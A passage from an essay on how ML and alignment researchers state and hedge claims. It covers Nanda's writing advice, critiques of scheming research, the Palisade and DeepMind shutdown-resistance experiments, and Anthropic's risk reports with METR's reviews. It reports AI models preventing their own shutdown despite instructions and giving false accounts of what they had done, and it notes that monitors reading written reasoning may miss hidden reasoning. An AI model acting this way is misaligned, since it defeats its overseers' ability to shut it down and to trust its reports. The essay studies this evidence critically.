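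The broader summaries dropped a claim's scope but often kept words such as "suggests" and "may". This complicates the advice to narrow a claim rather than hedge it, because a summary can drop "in this model, on these three datasets" and keep a vague "may". Authors can make the scope harder to drop by putting it in the subject of the claim, as in "Qwen3-32B does X", since a summary would then need a new subject to leave it out.

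Hedges that reach readers can also mislead them. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked current AI models whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which the models could not look up. When GPT-6-Astra had to answer yes or no, it correctly classified 98% of the questions as open. In its ordinary answers, it said so plainly only 8% of the time. It usually said that the question was open but described related work as having already covered most of it.

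Zyskind then gave the answers from six systems to other AI models, which had to decide whether to pursue each project. After a plain answer, 23% of them advised the researcher to explain how the project differed from earlier work, compared with 84% after an answer that was not plain. The study shows that cautious wording can hide what a writer would say if asked directly. Authors who follow Nanda's suggestion to check novelty with an AI model may therefore come away thinking their work is less new than it is. The study doesn't show that hedging puts human researchers off, because no people took part and the models almost never advised dropping the project.

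Telling the models to state their judgment first helped only a little, because the rest of the answer still made it unclear. A fixed format worked. The models gave their judgment first, then exactly what the closest earlier paper had left unanswered, and Astra's share of plain answers rose from 8% to 95%. Authors can write limitations the same way, by stating what they believe and then naming the specific gap in the evidence.

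### Claiming too little

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), Bowman argues that researchers in natural language processing had reacted to hype by making AI systems sound worse than they were. For example, a 2017 paper showed that adding distracting sentences to a reading test fooled the best systems of the time. The strongest scored 39 out of 100 on one version of the altered test. By 2019 a newer model scored 69, but researchers were still citing the 2017 result as a fact about current systems. Bowman also sampled ten analyses of language models from a 2021 conference, and none covered a model released after the summer of 2019.

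Bowman thinks this does practical harm. A company that can see its system working won't believe researchers who say it doesn't understand language, and may ignore their warnings about bias too. People who underestimate current systems will also be less prepared for stronger ones. So Bowman asks anyone reporting a failure to say what kind of model failed, whether it was much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it.

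Bowman says in a footnote that underclaiming in this sense often means playing down other people's methods, which is different from being modest about one's own results. Many of these examples are overclaims about failure. A test of one old model doesn't support the broad claim that "current systems can't do this." Interpretability researchers who report that a method failed should say which model and task they tried it on, as Nanda recommends for positive results.

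A blanket hedge such as "These results may not generalize" is true of nearly every paper, so readers can't use it to tell strong evidence from weak. With a specific limitation, such as "We tested only models under 3 billion parameters, and the effect shrank as they got bigger", readers can see what to doubt and why. Nanda thinks well of authors who discuss a limitation and then explain why it is less serious than it looks, which they can do only if the limitation is specific.

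Carlini goes further and tells authors not to hedge in the abstract at all. They should "just state the clean (but true) version" of the result, because everyone knows they have only a few sentences. This is closer to Nanda's advice than it sounds, since a narrow claim can be both clean and true. But if the result is in doubt, the author has no version that is both clean and true. Carlini's own solution is to run more experiments, and he has several times spent hours on them just to be able to change "sometimes" to "usually".

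Nanda himself raises another objection, that researchers have an incentive to make papers objective and easy to defend, so they leave out much of their tacit knowledge, the most valuable thing they learned. This includes what went wrong, how to choose the settings, and hunches about the big picture that they believe after months of work but can't prove. He suggests putting this material in the first appendix or an accompanying blog post, where authors can take more liberties. An appendix keeps the hunches separate from the claims, but he says hardly anyone reads appendices. A blog post may reach more readers, but they will see the hunches without the evidence beside them, so the author needs to label them as hunches.

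### Narrative and candor

Nanda wants a paper to tell a short story built around its claims. To find that story, he suggests asking, among other questions, which results would be most exciting to show someone. By his own argument, those are the results most likely to be false. In the example with 100 results, keeping only the exciting ones would raise the share that are false from 80% to 92%. As a safeguard, he wants authors to check their results before writing, by reimplementing the critical experiments in a different way if they can and verifying at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning.

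Checking protects against false results but not against a misleading selection of true ones. Carlini also thinks of an introduction as a story, and says that when readers would dismiss an idea outright, the author should arrange the evidence so that they reach the conclusion themselves. He did this in a paper that offered a procedure for testing whether AI models can withstand attacks, but was mainly meant to make readers realize that almost everyone, probably including them, was getting these tests wrong. An author can do this honestly if the paper also includes the evidence against the conclusion. If it doesn't, readers will feel that they worked out the answer themselves and have even less reason to look for what is missing.

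Nanda says in a footnote that he may not follow his own advice on papers. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but his post has the same problem he warns authors about. If readers remember one sentence from its passage on peer review, it may well be that randomized trials proved reviewers prefer shiny work, and a footnote about his own lapses won't correct that.

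## Similar norms elsewhere in alignment research

Before Nanda, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt told machine learning authors to separate what they found from what they suspect. Their paper *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticizes four habits: presenting speculation as explanation; crediting a new idea with gains that came from something else, such as better tuning; adding mathematics that impresses readers without clarifying anything; and choosing words that suggest more than the experiments show. Nanda covers similar ground but says less about word choice, which matters a great deal when the subject is what an AI model is trying to do.

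### What each norm asks authors to disclose

Conferences have turned some of these norms into checklists. ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors in its *Paper Writing Best Practices* to state their claims, explain how the results support them, and identify limitations, which it labels "honesty". It also asks them to report how many settings they tried during development and how they picked the final one. Nanda asks how authors chose their examples, but his post on papers doesn't ask for that count. NeurIPS, another large conference, asks whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the paper's scope. It also tells reviewers not to penalize honesty about limitations, though they may not follow that instruction.

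Luke Muehlhauser wrote *Reasoning Transparency* (2017) for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, whose staff often have to rely on other people's research. He asks authors to say how confident they are in each major claim and what kind of support they have for it. Readers should treat a claim based on a close reading of the studies differently from one based on the word of two experts, even if the author is equally confident in both.

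On LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers post their work, authors often open with an "epistemic status", a line or two on how sure they are and how much effort went into the post. This label is prominent, but it applies to the whole post rather than to individual claims. Anthropic's interpretability team does something similar for preliminary work. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved tool for reading concepts out of a model's middle layers, with a notice that readers should treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. The notice covers both the description of the tool, which readers can check against the published code, and the claim that it works better than two earlier tools.

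Nanda's version adds advice on the claim itself. He asks authors to pick one of his five kinds of claim and look for ways the claim could be false even if the evidence is true. But his version gives readers no way to compare one author's "suggestive" with another's. Muehlhauser is happy for authors to give probabilities, while Nanda thinks explicit numbers are usually overkill. Nanda has a point when nobody will ever settle the claim, because an invented 80% only looks precise. But an author could easily write "we think there is an 80% chance that this holds on a model ten times larger", and other researchers could later check how often such predictions came true.

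### Claims that models scheme

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticize research on scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing goals the developers did not intend). They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Some trainers believed their apes were signing sentences. When Herbert Terrace reviewed video of Nim, the chimpanzee in his own project, he found that many of Nim's signs copied what the teacher had just signed.

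In the paper, Summerfield and colleagues mainly argue that researchers who study scheming are too quick to attribute human traits to models, rely too much on anecdotes, and lack a clear theory of what would count as scheming. They also criticize studies without proper control conditions. They want better research on scheming and do not claim to have shown that models can't scheme.

Researchers who study scheming could fairly answer the criticism about anecdotes by pointing out that one trustworthy case is enough to show that a model can deceive its developers. But they would still need controls to show that the case was deception and not confusion or role-play, and one case doesn't show how often deception happens.

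### The dispute over shutdown

In May 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, announced that AI models had prevented their own shutdown "despite explicit instructions to the contrary". As far as Palisade knew, nobody had seen this before. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quoted the announcement and listed how many times per 100 runs each model prevented its shutdown: 79 for OpenAI's o3, 30 for its codex-mini, 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

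The models were solving math problems when they were told that their machine would shut down before they could finish. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025), Palisade's fuller account, explains that the 79 comes from the initial runs, before the researchers added an instruction to allow the shutdown. With that instruction, three OpenAI models still prevented the shutdown in some runs, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied. The 79 and the phrase about explicit instructions are both accurate, but combining them produces a claim that the initial runs do not support.

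Some commenters blamed conflicting instructions, since a model could not both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. Palisade responded by testing four clearer prompts, which made the behavior less common but did not end it. Codex-mini still prevented the shutdown in 47% of runs when told to allow it "even if you have not completed the task". The researchers disclose in a footnote that they had by then slightly changed the setup in ways that increased the behavior, so the 47% is not comparable with the earlier 30%.

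Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Nanda then rebuilt the test, mainly for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and reported the results in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). Their measure was stricter than Palisade's, which had counted only runs in which a model succeeded in preventing the shutdown. They counted any response other than going straight to the step that triggered the shutdown. When Gemini failed this test despite an advance warning, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress, so they told it that the shutdown instruction took precedence over all others.

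| Test | Result | Wording it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Palisade, no instruction to allow shutdown | o3 prevented it in 79 of 100 runs | "In this setup, o3 usually prevented a shutdown that would interrupt its task" |
| Palisade, told to allow it even with the task unfinished | Codex-mini prevented it in 47% of runs | "At least one model often disobeyed a clear instruction to allow shutdown" |
| DeepMind, told in advance to comply | Gemini complied at once in 84% of 1,000 runs | "Gemini did not always comply at once", but not "Gemini prevented shutdown 16% of the time" |
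| DeepMind, told that shutdown takes precedence | Gemini complied at once in all 1,000 runs; o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 | "This instruction removed the behavior in these models and this setup" |

At 95% confidence, zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, and zero in 500 with a rate of up to about 0.6%. Rajamanoharan and Nanda acknowledge that more runs might turn up a failure and that the behavior could return in a modified setup. They did not report testing codex-mini, the model for which Palisade reported the 47% figure, so their result doesn't contradict Palisade's. They tried Palisade's clearer prompts in their own setup, where these worked less well than their own wording. Palisade's researchers later said that DeepMind's wording had not ended the behavior in every model they tested.

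Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude both that attempts to avoid shutdown are "a direct result of ambiguity" in the instructions and that this setup provides little evidence for a survival drive. Their experiments support the second statement better, because a model with a weak preference for staying on, which clear instructions could override, would also have complied every time. They admit this possibility, which makes the first statement a mild case of overclaiming.

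They also told Gemini that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model, and it complied in every run. In another test, the shutdown came after the task, and all three models complied in every run. Palisade had found that a warning that the model would "never run again" made all the models it tested prevent shutdown substantially more often. The two findings about warnings are compatible, because Palisade added its warning without DeepMind's statement about precedence. A commenter on Palisade's post combined a similar warning with a prompt that spelled out how allowing shutdown would earn points, and the models avoided shutdown in at most 2 of 100 runs. The commenter had tuned the prompt on two of the models and said to trust those results less.

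Another commenter objected that DeepMind had asked the wrong question. The commenter argued that staying on helps with almost any goal, so a capable model will tend to find reasons to prevent a shutdown, and developers can't write an instruction against every such case. One of the authors replied that a model that stays on to finish a specific task doesn't necessarily have a general tendency to preserve itself. The author did not rule out such a tendency, but said this case was no longer evidence for it. The objection still matters for safety because a model can be hard to turn off without fearing death.

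Palisade's researchers have since agreed that the models were largely trying to complete their task, and say they never claimed that the cause was an overall drive to survive. In their post, they had written that it was impossible to say for certain why the models did it. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much a few carefully chosen prompts can show. If researchers try hundreds of prompts, they can probably find one that produces a behavior and another that removes it. Both sides' results would be easier to weigh if they reported how many prompts they tried, much as ICML asks for a count of settings.

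Palisade published its code and unfiltered transcripts. In *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, a talk hosted by FAR.AI, the speaker contrasts the common practice of publishing transcripts of selected runs with that of the social sciences, where researchers record every step in handling their data. Two of Palisade's critics, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, built their own version of its shutdown test before the code was out and used the transcripts to check that it behaved like the original. Later, in BlueDot's *Shutdown resistance revisited*, a participant in a one-week project repeated the test on o4-mini and found resistance in about 15% of 100 runs, with a 95% interval of 8–22%.

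Palisade Research's fundraising post *Help keep AI under human control* restates the finding as "some frontier AI agents resist being shut down even when instructed otherwise". The word "some" makes this an existence claim, which the evidence supports. "Resist" is more of a problem because many readers will take it to mean that the model wants to survive. "Prevent a shutdown in order to finish a task" would be longer but harder to misread.

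### Safety assurances

AI companies make similar claims when they assess the risk from their own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute to a catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low.

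Anthropic argues for that rating through numbered claims. One is that unknown, severe misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". Four weaker claims support it, two worded as "unlikely" and two as "somewhat unlikely". Whether they add up to "very unlikely" depends on how much they overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts at even odds and that the four lines of evidence, each taken alone, would lower the probability to 20%, 35%, 35% and 20%. If they are independent, the combined odds are

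(0.20/0.80)² × (0.35/0.65)² ≈ 0.018,

which is a probability of just under 2%. If they all depend on the same assumption, the reader should stay closer to 20%. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda suggests asking how well the result of one experiment would let you predict the result of the next. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models notice tests more often than the company believes, which could weaken several lines of evidence at once.

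In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

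These judgments are compatible because METR's best guess rested mainly on the models' limited capability, which will become a weaker reason as models improve. "METR agrees that the risk is low" would be a poor summary because it leaves out that reason and the date of the assessment, which covered models as of July 2026.

An author can also disclose the evidence well and still not have enough of it. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) assessed an earlier report separately for the adequacy of its information and the rigor of its analysis, and found the evidence "generally clearly represented". Jurkovic and colleagues also acknowledge that their own review was relatively lightweight and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither.

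Nanda wants readers to be able to weigh the evidence, and with safety assurances they often can't. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In November METR published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from which Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers move faster. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But they have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, and METR says much of that evidence has several plausible interpretations. In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low,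 but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the field can't develop safety standards while it relies on opaque judgment, and that companies don't make standardized claims that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's numbered claims are a step toward such standardized claims, but "somewhat unlikely" would be hard to prove wrong.

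Anthropic's interpretability team has stated the limits of its own tools in a form readers can act on. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team has moved from trying to understand networks fully to safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months, much as Nanda's team had a year earlier. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs. The team does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense, so a reader knows to keep other safeguards in place. Lindsey adds that the tools' unreliability matters because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more.

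### AI-written research

In January 2026 a GitHub user turned advice by Nanda, Steinhardt and two other researchers into standing instructions for Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. The resulting *Comprehensive ML Paper Writing Guide* (max-andr, 2026) keeps the five kinds of claim, the warning about overclaiming and the strict p-value thresholds. Alasdair MacLullich (2026) copied it within two hours.

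The guide also has a style rule, "hedge words should almost always be dropped," that conflicts with Nanda's advice and does not appear in his post on papers. If nobody has tested whether a probe relies on sentence length, an assistant that deletes "may" from "The probe may rely on sentence length" turns a guess into a finding. It would be safer to tell the assistant to replace the hedge with the reason for it, as in "We did not test whether the probe relies on sentence length."

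The guide leaves out Nanda's advice to check the critical experiments before starting to write. The omission matters more when an assistant writes the draft. Nous Research's *ML Paper Writing for Top AI Conferences*, another set of instructions built partly on Nanda's advice, has the assistant start from a repository of code and results and encourages it to deliver drafts proactively. When Nanda argues for documenting limitations, he assumes that authors know far more about the work than their readers do. An assistant that sees only the final files won't know about failed runs and abandoned prompts unless somebody recorded them.

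AI models can also give false accounts of their own work. When Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade asked models to repeat their instructions and explain what they had done, some copied the instruction correctly and then reported doing the opposite. Others said they had followed an instruction to override the shutdown, when they had been told to allow it. The researchers give examples but no rate, so we know that this happened in models from 2025 but not how often.

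*Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, from a lab at Columbia University, requires members to write all first drafts without AI and to know their code and experiments well enough to answer a reasonable first follow-up question without consulting an AI assistant. Nanda is more relaxed about drafts. He suggests asking a model for one to get past writer's block, but tells authors not to copy it into the paper. The follow-up question is a useful test whether or not a model wrote the first draft, because authors who don't know how hard they tuned the baseline can't judge whether to call their evidence "compelling".
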